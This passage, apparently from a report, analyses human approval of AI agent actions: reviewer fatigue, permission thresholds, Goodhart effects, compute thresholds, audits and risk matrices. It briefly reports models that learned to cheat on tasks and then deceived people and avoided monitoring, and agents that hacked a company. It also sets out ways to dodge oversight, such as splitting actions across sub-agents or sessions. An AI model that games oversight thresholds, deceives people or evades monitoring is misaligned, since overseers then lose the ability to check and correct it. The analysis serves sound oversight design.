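Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. If a review costs $1, a 17% catch rate makes it worthwhile when the expected loss is above $5.88. At a 5% catch rate, the expected loss has to be above $20.

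The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. People whose own files aren't at risk may approve commands they would refuse on their own machines, though knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful. The post doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode blocked in the study, and a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. The programmer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that automated review is better than constantly asking people, but pointed out that auto mode let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

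Figures from ordinary use are consistent with inattentive reviewers but don't prove that reviewers are inattentive. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could be the correct rate if only 3% of requests deserve refusal. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. About half of users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command. A threshold that sends too many requests can therefore lead people to stop reviewing them.

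*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from who used each mode and for what.

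### Why rare mistakes are easier to miss

Players of a browser game did much better than Anthropic's testers. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 timed decisions to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. The average player caught two-thirds of the threats. However, the game warned players about threats, and about 34% of the commands were dangerous.

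Players also blocked safe commands, including a routine one for clearing old build files, which they refused 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. These results come from a game rather than a controlled study, but they show why a catch rate means little without the rate of wrongly refused actions.

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell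 them from other objects about as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. The effect did not differ reliably between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the published average may be too high. None of these studies had people review approval requests.

If the effect carries over, a lower threshold can reduce the catch rate even when the reviewer isn't tired. The office agent's 43 replies, deletions and orders include all three of its serious mistakes, so 7% of those requests are harmful. If the manager lowers the threshold until all 223 actions need approval, only 1.3% of requests are harmful, and the manager has more reason to expect that the next one is safe.

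### What the request shows

The most commonly missed threat in the game was the command "npm run analyze", which players approved 65% of the time. The name sounds harmless, but the command runs whatever script the project's settings contain, and in this case the script sent data to an outside server. The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, included the script.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much improving the requests can help. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what went into the file.

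The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
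| The same facts, with a summary of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Compared with the short description, the summary raised the catch rate from 45% to about 76% but doubled the review time. For a reviewer who earns $40 an hour, the extra 17 seconds cost about 19 cents, so the summary is worth using when the expected loss is above about 61 cents. The summary's advantage over the full log is less certain. Its adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower, but the data were also compatible with no difference.

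Some mistakes show reviewers no sign that anything is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. People readily found the defect when the automatic checks failed, but when the checks passed, they often missed it while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic tests that couldn't reveal it. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor guide to how often they catch mistakes.

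### Rules that send the decision back

Standing rules might reduce repeated requests, since people can decide once, before they are tired or in a hurry. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond it, including reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

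One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and asked the person about the rest. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
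|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for excess actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action. The difference from the automated reviewer was 14.5 points, but it was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules also didn't reliably save time, because people had to set them up.

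People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead under standing rules, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. For access to private information, "never" would have stopped two excess actions and blocked nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance which cases would come up. But people also approved 24 of 56 excess actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

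It is unclear why people with standing rules approved more of the requests they saw. They saw only the requests their own rules sent back to them, so the groups did not judge quite the same set. Everyone reported a similarly high sense of control, including the people whose rules stopped the least.

A good threshold can achieve little by itself, as the group with an automated reviewer shows. The reviewer sorted actions almost perfectly, sending people all seven excess actions and only three necessary ones, but people still approved nearly half of the excess actions. Fatigue probably wasn't the main reason, since they had only ten requests in a short session. They may have liked the suggestions. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

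An excess action is not always harmful, and no one in this simulation could lose real money or files. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. But the result was similar among the people recruited at the start, where standing rules stopped 25 points less overreach than requiring approval for every action.

A real system would also have to categorize each tool. Yan had a language model classify tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 unseen tools, its full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69%, and its main label matched for 90%. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in a blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut the failures to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The simulated day used fixed categories, so these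 errors would be in addition to the approvals.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

In Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, the chance that they judge request number ℓ correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their reliability starts to fall. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is right half the time at request 50 and 20% of the time from request 65 onwards. Turan tried three capacities on the same 125 actions.

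| Capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A dangerous action can get through because the system never sends it for review or because the reviewer misses it. Sending more actions means fewer dangerous ones skip review, but it also tires the reviewer, who then misses more. Safety therefore rises and then falls as more actions are sent, a pattern Turan calls an inverted U.

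This shape depends on the assumed fatigue, but fatigue alone does not produce it. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches 20% of dangerous actions. If the extra requests were as likely to be dangerous as the earlier ones, a reviewer who received more requests would always catch more dangerous actions in total. The total falls only when the extra requests are mostly harmless and the reviewer reaches them before some of the dangerous ones.

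The office agent's work fits that description. Suppose the manager has a capacity of 25 and the requests arrive in random order.

| Actions that need approval | Requests | Average reliability | Mistakes caught, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 3 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Orders, replies and deletions | 43 | 92% | 2.8 |
| All actions | 223 | 36% | 1.1 |

The manager does five times as much work in the last row as in the middle one but catches fewer than half as many mistakes.

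Real catch rates would probably be lower, because the simulated reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. But the model also ignores recovery during breaks. If a break restores most of a person's attention, spreading 223 requests over a day would reduce the catch rate less than the table suggests.

### What a study of real reviewers would have to show

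The closest evidence from real work is *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

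That looks like habituation, but the agents' code may also have improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality, so they couldn't tell whether the later approvals were mistakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Before a manager raises the office agent's spending limit because its last 224 orders were approved, someone has to check that those orders were correct.

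To measure a fatigue curve, researchers would have to plant harmful requests at random points in people's own work. They would have to randomly assign people different numbers of requests and separately vary the share that are harmful, to distinguish the effect of fatigue from the effect of harmful requests being rare. They would also need to record how many safe requests people refuse, and run the study long enough to see whether breaks help.

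To confirm the inverted U, the study would have to show that the total number of harmful actions caught falls as the threshold sends reviewers more requests, counting harmful actions it doesn't send as misses. A falling catch rate would not be enough, because the total can rise while the rate falls. A reviewer who stops 17% of 100 harmful requests catches 17, while one who stops 10% of 200 catches 20.

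To have an 80% chance of telling a 17% catch rate from a 5% one, such a study would need about 106 harmful requests in each group. If one request in 100 is harmful, each group would need more than 10,000 requests in total, and even more if each reviewer supplies many of the answers.

### Limiting the load and testing the reviewers

Firms can limit reviewers' workload without waiting for that study. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and period of time. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The firm should also track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often reviewers refuse them.

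At 33 seconds each, the office agent's 43 requests would take about 24 minutes and all 223 would take just over two hours. A manager with half an hour to spare can review the 43 properly. If the agent finds more work, the extra requests should wait so that the manager doesn't have to hurry.

Reid and colleagues also recommend planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. This gives the firm its own estimate of *d*, though only a rough one if the test is small. If the manager catches three of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. As in Anthropic's study, approving a planted error must not set off the real action.

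Planted errors may also help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding searches with a known target, followed by feedback, raised detection in the other searches from 68.0% to 75.6%. But when all the planted targets were the same letter, people got no better at finding the other letter. If a firm plants only payment errors, the manager may not get better at noticing a confidential attachment.

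Airports already insert images of fictional threats into X-rays of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* found that screeners recognize some of these images as artificial, which could make them less useful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also led people to report more targets that weren't there. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image, so a second reviewer may be a reasonable alternative where the stakes justify the cost.

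Another remedy is to ask about plans instead of single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. The difference does suggest that people engage more with plans.

People can also check an agent's work after approving its plan. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight participants disliked confirming the work only at the end, but one said it would be easier to do the job themselves than to check every step. The participants wanted checkpoints along the way. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, so that routine steps go ahead without a response.

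### When a lower threshold catches less

A lower threshold can reduce safety even with catch rates close to those Anthropic measured. Suppose the manager stops 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If the threshold sends 43 requests, the manager catches an average of 0.51 of the three serious mistakes. If a lower threshold sends all 223 actions in random order, the average catch rate falls to 7.7% and the manager catches an average of 0.23.

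Sending fewer than 43 requests isn't safer either. If only the three orders need approval, the manager never reviews the contract or the price list, and so catches an average of 0.17 mistakes.

If all mistakes are equally harmful, reviewing everything would catch more than reviewing the 43 requests only if the other 180 actions contained at least four serious mistakes. That many seems unlikely, because those actions consist of reading messages and moving attachments. If the manager still wants them checked, software is a better choice because auto mode's catch rate stayed flat however long the session lasted, and the manager would still have only 43 requests to read.

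## Whether the measures can be gamed

Suppose a colleague of the office manager wants $420 of toner without waiting for approval. Orders above $150 need a review, so the colleague asks the office agent to place three orders of $140. The firm spends the same money, but the manager sees none of the orders, and the log shows that each one obeyed the rule. A tractor's ground speed can't be split up this way to stay under a limit.

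In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces Goodhart's law to this remark. For example, small orders may have been safe for years partly because nobody had a reason to keep orders small.

### Four ways a proxy fails

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and both *Embedded Agency* and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize them.

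Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy is only partly correlated with the goal, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. Suppose a firm tries 20 agents on 50 orders each and gives looser oversight to any with a perfect record. If all 20 get 5% of orders wrong in the long run, there is an 80% chance that at least one will have a perfect record. Any such agent will still get 5% of orders wrong under the looser oversight. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest type to correct, because a firm can allow for luck in its estimate.

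In extremal Goodhart, optimizing a proxy pushes it into a range where its relationship with the goal changes. Among the office's usual suppliers, cheaper orders are less risky because there is less money to lose. But an agent that always minimizes the price may buy from unknown sellers, where a very low price is a sign of fraud. This change is harder to anticipate because the old records contain few such sellers.

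Causal Goodhart occurs when changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Reviewers who spend longer on each request may catch more mistakes because they are careful. If the firm disables the "approve" button for 30 seconds, everyone will take at least 30 seconds, but careless reviewers may look at their phones while they wait and catch no more mistakes than before.

The toner order is an example of adversarial Goodhart, in which someone with a different aim manipulates the proxy. The other three types of Goodhart effect can happen even when everyone is honest.

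El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the true goal differ by a very large amount. Agents' mistakes seem to fit the strong form. The price of a mistaken order is usually a fair guide to the loss, but an email that costs nothing to send can occasionally ruin a contract.

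### Who has a reason to game them

Developers and deployers benefit if their agent falls into a tier with lighter oversight, because reviewers cost money and customers dislike delays. Both groups also choose much of what gets measured, and developers write the labels on their tools. A developer could combine 500 file edits into one command, or sell one powerful agent as two that each have modest permissions and pass messages to each other.

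Users want fewer interruptions, and they can get them by splitting orders, starting a new session to restart the clock, or switching the prompts off, as many Claude Code users do. Most, like the colleague who wants toner, don't intend any harm.

Training can push an agent toward actions that need less oversight, even though the agent has no stake in a lighter tier. Suppose developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, and 10% of its requests for approval are refused or go unanswered. Routes that need no approval then earn more reward on average, even if they are more dangerous. Training will favor those routes unless the reward also includes a penalty for danger.

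*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied models trained against an imperfect score. It did not examine adversarial Goodhart, in which a model strategically manipulates the score, because its models were too weak to do this, but it warned that later models might be capable of it. According to the Chinese technology column *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), Anthropic found in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and avoid monitoring, even in situations their training had not covered. Anthropic now has thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

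Both findings are reasons not to assume that agents pass the fourth test of a good hazard parameter, which is that the machine has no interest in misreporting it. However, neither finding involves an agent splitting orders to stay under a limit.

### Splitting cash deposits

Banks have dealt for decades with customers who split transactions to stay under a threshold. US banks must report to the Treasury any cash transaction of more than $10,000. Someone with $45,000 in cash could avoid a report by making five deposits of $9,000, so in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions for that purpose, which is known as "structuring". The ban applies even if the money came from a legal source. Banks must also add together the cash transactions they know one person has made in a day, so anyone splitting deposits has to spread them over several days or several banks.

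A ban on splitting depends on the person's purpose, which is much harder to prove than an amount. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and came back with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting was illegal. Later that year, Congress removed the requirement to prove such knowledge.

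Under the easier standard, the Internal Revenue Service seized money from small businesses that made frequent deposits below $10,000, including some that had earned all of it legally. In 2019, Congress restricted these seizures to money from an illegal source or money that someone had split up to hide another crime.

A firm that banned its staff from splitting orders to avoid review would struggle to tell when they had done it, and the same is true of an agent. Three $140 orders in a week could be an attempt to avoid review, or the office could have run out of three things. Asking an agent why it placed three orders may not help, since its explanation may be inaccurate, so it is easier to add up the orders than to judge the motive.

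### Training-compute thresholds

AI law has its own single-number trigger. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that computers perform while a model learns. For most language models, a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here *N* is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it is trained on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

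Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, writes that legislators favor compute because it is easy to count and hard to fake. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly says that compute is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Developers can calculate compute before training starts, but they can't test for dangerous abilities until they have a model. Calculating it in advance also lets them aim for a figure below the threshold. If the developer in the example stops at 15 trillion tokens, the total is 9 × 10²⁴, just under the European Union's threshold.

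| Law | Threshold | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force; models above it are presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | In force; some duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed in amended form in March 2026, with the same revenue test |
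| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked |

A developer can stay below these thresholds without faking anything. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers questions. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). SB 53 counts fine-tuning compute, but none of the threshold regimes Ansari compares counts the compute used to answer questions. He suggests that a capability that normally needs 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make many attempts at each answer.

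Models below the compute threshold can also become more capable as developers get better at training. On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and expected AI to speed up that work. The threshold may therefore miss leading models even if nobody tries to avoid it.

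California's AI safety law, SB 53, has already failed to cover a serious incident. After OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state said the case did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objected that this would burden smaller developers and favor rich laboratories. A revenue test could spare most smaller developers. Sacks also put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, well above McCandlish's figures for Claude. Both estimates could be right for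 different companies, but outsiders can't easily check because most laboratories keep their compute secret.

Ansari concludes that compute still works as a pre-screen for deciding which models get a closer look, but not as an entire regulatory regime. It is acceptable for a pre-screen to miss some models if regulators have another way to reach them. The EU act provides one by letting the European Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk.

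### A speed limit for AI development

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so a lower loss usually means a stronger model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but listed three drawbacks of pretraining loss as a measure.

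First, pretraining loss doesn't change when reinforcement learning improves a model. The table gives Anthropic's internal capability scores and the losses that 极客慢生活 reports.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

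Kaplan's next objection is that developers could make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about whether an unusual choice of training data was gaming or ordinary research.

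Even honest developers may measure different things. Manheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with a loss of 1.2 per word. If one uses 1.25 tokens per word and the other uses 1.5, their losses per token are 0.96 and 0.80, so the second looks much closer to the limit. Counting an agent's commands has the same problem when one agent uses a single command for work that takes another agent fifty.

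Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

Larsen and colleagues still support the limit. They expect auditors to notice the worst gaming and the companies to improve the standard over time. A measure that developers can game may be better than no measure, but Larsen and colleagues' argument depends on a third party checking the measure, and Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify one.

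### How the candidates compare

Each hazard parameter for agents has some of these weaknesses. The table gives the usual arrangement, which an operator may be able to improve.

| Candidate | Who reports the value | How someone can split it | Where the harm can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action rate | The software that runs the agent | Use several sub-agents with separate counters | Fewer actions that each do more |
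| Run length | A timer in the same software | Start a new session | More work per minute |
| Reversibility | The tool's developer | Take many steps that are each reversible | Effects outside the system, such as what a recipient has learned |
| Spending | The bank or card company | Use several orders, payees or days | Actions that cost nothing, such as emails |
| Privilege | The operator's own records | Use several agents that pass information on | Misuse of data the agent is allowed to read |
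| Autonomy level | The developer, or an outside certifier | Divide the product into parts with lower grades | Requests that a person approves without reading |

Spending has the most reliable reporter, because the bank has its own reasons to count correctly and neither the agent nor its developer controls the count. The autonomy level is probably the easiest to game, because a developer can lower it by adding an approval prompt that everyone clicks through, without making any action safer. All six measures can be split, and none covers every kind of harm, so measuring one of them better can't solve the whole problem.

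### Defenses and what they cost

#### Running totals

A running total directly counters splitting, and European payment rules already use one. If the manager reviews anything that takes a colleague's orders above $300 in a week, the third toner order needs approval. The total has to cover every agent and session, like a shared token bucket.

Limiting totals also leads to more reviews of harmless work. A team that spends $80 a day on supplies would pass a $300 weekly limit every Thursday. A longer period would catch actions split up over more time, but it would also flag more teams like this one. Totals also need a common unit. Dollars are easy to add, but there is no obvious way to add a deleted file to a confidential email.

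#### Measurement outside the agent's reach

If the shared drive or the bank counts the agent's actions, the agent and its developer can't choose what counts as an action. But each service records only part of the agent's work, so the operator has to connect several of them and sometimes reveal private information to them. Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to keep records of large training runs. The same companies could record how customers use models, but checking individual queries would intrude on privacy much more than checking training runs. McCandlish acknowledged that even publishing Anthropic's compute figures would put the company at some competitive disadvantage.

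#### Random audits

Audits can detect gaming that no counter is designed to catch. Suppose a deployer gains *G* by claiming a lighter tier, an audit happens with probability *a* and detects the false claim with probability *d*, and the penalty is *F*. Gaming doesn't pay on average if

a × d × F > G

If the lighter tier saves a deployer $10,000 a year, the penalty for a false claim is $100,000, and auditors catch half of false claims, regulators have to audit more than 20% of deployers each year to make false claims unprofitable. At $5,000 per audit, the average cost is more than $1,000 a year per deployer, including honest ones. A higher penalty would allow fewer audits, but it would also make a wrongful finding more damaging.

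The formula suits companies better than agents, which don't pay fines. An audit affects an agent only if someone uses the result to retrain or restrict it. Audits are also much better at catching habits than rare events. If someone splits one order in ten, a random sample of 30 orders has a 96% chance of including a split one. If they split one in 1,000, the chance is 3%.

Independent audits are also hard to get into law. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 would have required them starting in 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement while narrowing the bill to address opponents' concerns.

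#### Undisclosed thresholds

Keeping the limit secret makes it harder to aim just below it, but people can easily discover a fixed limit by seeing which order prices trigger a review. By repeatedly halving the range, someone could find a limit between $0 and $1,000 to the nearest dollar in about ten orders.

Changing the limit at random works better. If the software picks a new limit between $100 and $200 for each order, a $140 order has a 40% chance of review, and at least one of the three toner orders gets reviewed 78% of the time. The drawback is that some honest $110 orders have to wait for review, while some $190 orders go through unreviewed.

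Secrecy suits internal checks better than legal duties, because companies need to know which rules apply to them. The US tax service, for example, publishes the tax rules but keeps secret the formula it uses to score returns for audit. A firm could similarly publish its spending limit but keep its choice of extra checks secret.

#### Periodic recalibration

A compute threshold goes out of date even if nobody games it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations will take only 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. To keep covering that capability, a regulator has to lower the threshold tenfold in that time.

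Lawmakers have tried several ways to let thresholds be adjusted over time. California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds. It also included a $10 million cost test for fine-tuned models, adjusted each year for inflation. That adjustment would have gone the wrong way, because $10 million already buys more computing each year. According to the Assembly's analysis, SB 53 lost a provision that let the attorney general make adjustments by regulation. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a new bill that goes further than either. Every quarter, the state's emergency services office would adjust the share of their computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories could devote to AI that improves itself.

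Frequent changes make it harder for companies to plan and give them more chances to lobby. Recalibration also depends on records that gaming may already have distorted. If colleagues have been splitting large orders into small ones, the office's records will contain hundreds of successful orders just below $150 and hardly any above it. A manager who raises the limit because small orders have gone well would be relying on data that the old limit helped to create. The manager should first recombine orders that look like parts of one purchase and review a random sample of those below the limit.

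## Combining several measures, and what laws and standards require

The manager needs different limits to prevent the leaked price list and the order for 400 boxes of paper, and so needs a rule for combining several measures into one decision about how closely to oversee the office agent.

### Averages and worst values

Suppose the manager rates the agent from 1 (safest) to 5 on all six candidate measures. The agent acts every ten seconds, works for 37 minutes at a time and has a budget of $1,000, so it gets a 2 each for action rate, run length and spending. It gets a 4 for privilege because it can read the whole mailbox, and a 4 for autonomy because it asks only before paying. Nobody can unsend its emails, so it gets a 5 for reversibility.

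A weighted score multiplies each rating *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ* and adds the results:

S = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

The weights add up to 1. If they are equal, the agent scores 3.2, so a manager who requires closer oversight at 3.5 or above would not require it for this agent. If reversibility has 40% of the weight and the other measures have 12% each, the same agent scores 3.68 and needs closer oversight. The manager has to choose the weights by judgment, and anyone who dislikes the result can dispute them.

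A weighted score also lets a good rating make up for a bad one. The manager could lower the ratings for action rate and spending to 1 by slowing the agent down and cutting its budget. The score would fall from 3.68 to 3.44, below the threshold, but the agent would be just as likely to leak the price list.

Using the worst single rating as the overall rating keeps a low rating from offsetting a high one. The office agent gets a 5 however slowly it works. Cal/OSHA's proposed class of small farm machines worked the same way, because a machine had to meet all the limits on weight, power and speed. But any agent that can send an email would also get a 5, so the manager can't use the rating to decide which of ten such agents to watch first. Adding more ratings also produces more false alarms. If each of six ratings has an independent 10% chance of being wrongly high, 47% of safe agents will have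 at least one rating that is too high.

### Risk matrices and Cox's criticism

A risk matrix is a table with bands of probability on one side, bands of severity on the other and a priority in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that these tables can rank risks badly even when people fill them in correctly.

Part of the problem is the width of the bands. Suppose one cell covers actions with a 2% to 20% chance of losing $100 to $1,000. Their expected losses range from $2 to $200, but they all get the same priority. A 3% chance of losing $150 falls in this cell, while a 1.9% chance of losing $950 falls in a lower one, even though its expected loss is higher ($18 compared with $4.50). Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

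Matrices do even worse when common mistakes are mild and severe ones are rare, as they probably are in most office work. Cox wrote that they can then be "worse than useless". Suppose a matrix divides probability and severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, into low and high at 0.5, and the two always add up to 0.75. An action with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both scales, so it gets the lowest priority, although its expected harm is 0.14. An action with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 gets a higher priority, but its expected harm is only 0.09. The same reversal happens for any two actions that get different priorities, so the manager would do better to pick actions at random.

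Cox also objected that rating uncertain consequences requires judgment, so two people can give the same risk opposite ratings. And a priority does not show how much harm a review would prevent or what the review would cost, so it is a poor basis for allocating a reviewer's time.

### A military matrix for software

Cox listed an earlier version of the US military's system safety standard among the standards that had made risk matrices popular. A later version, *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), has a separate matrix for software that uses the software's degree of control instead of probability. The table condenses the standard's five categories of control and adds rough equivalents for the office agent.

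| Software control category | What it means | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The software controls something potentially dangerous, with no assured way to detect a fault and intervene before an accident | Emails go out immediately |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Independent safeguards have time to detect a fault and intervene, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | Emails wait ten minutes while separate software scans them |
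| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Someone or something else must complete the command, and each hazard has several independent safeguards | The manager presses "send", and two separate systems check for confidential files |
| 4. Influential | The software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting | The agent suggests which supplier to answer first |
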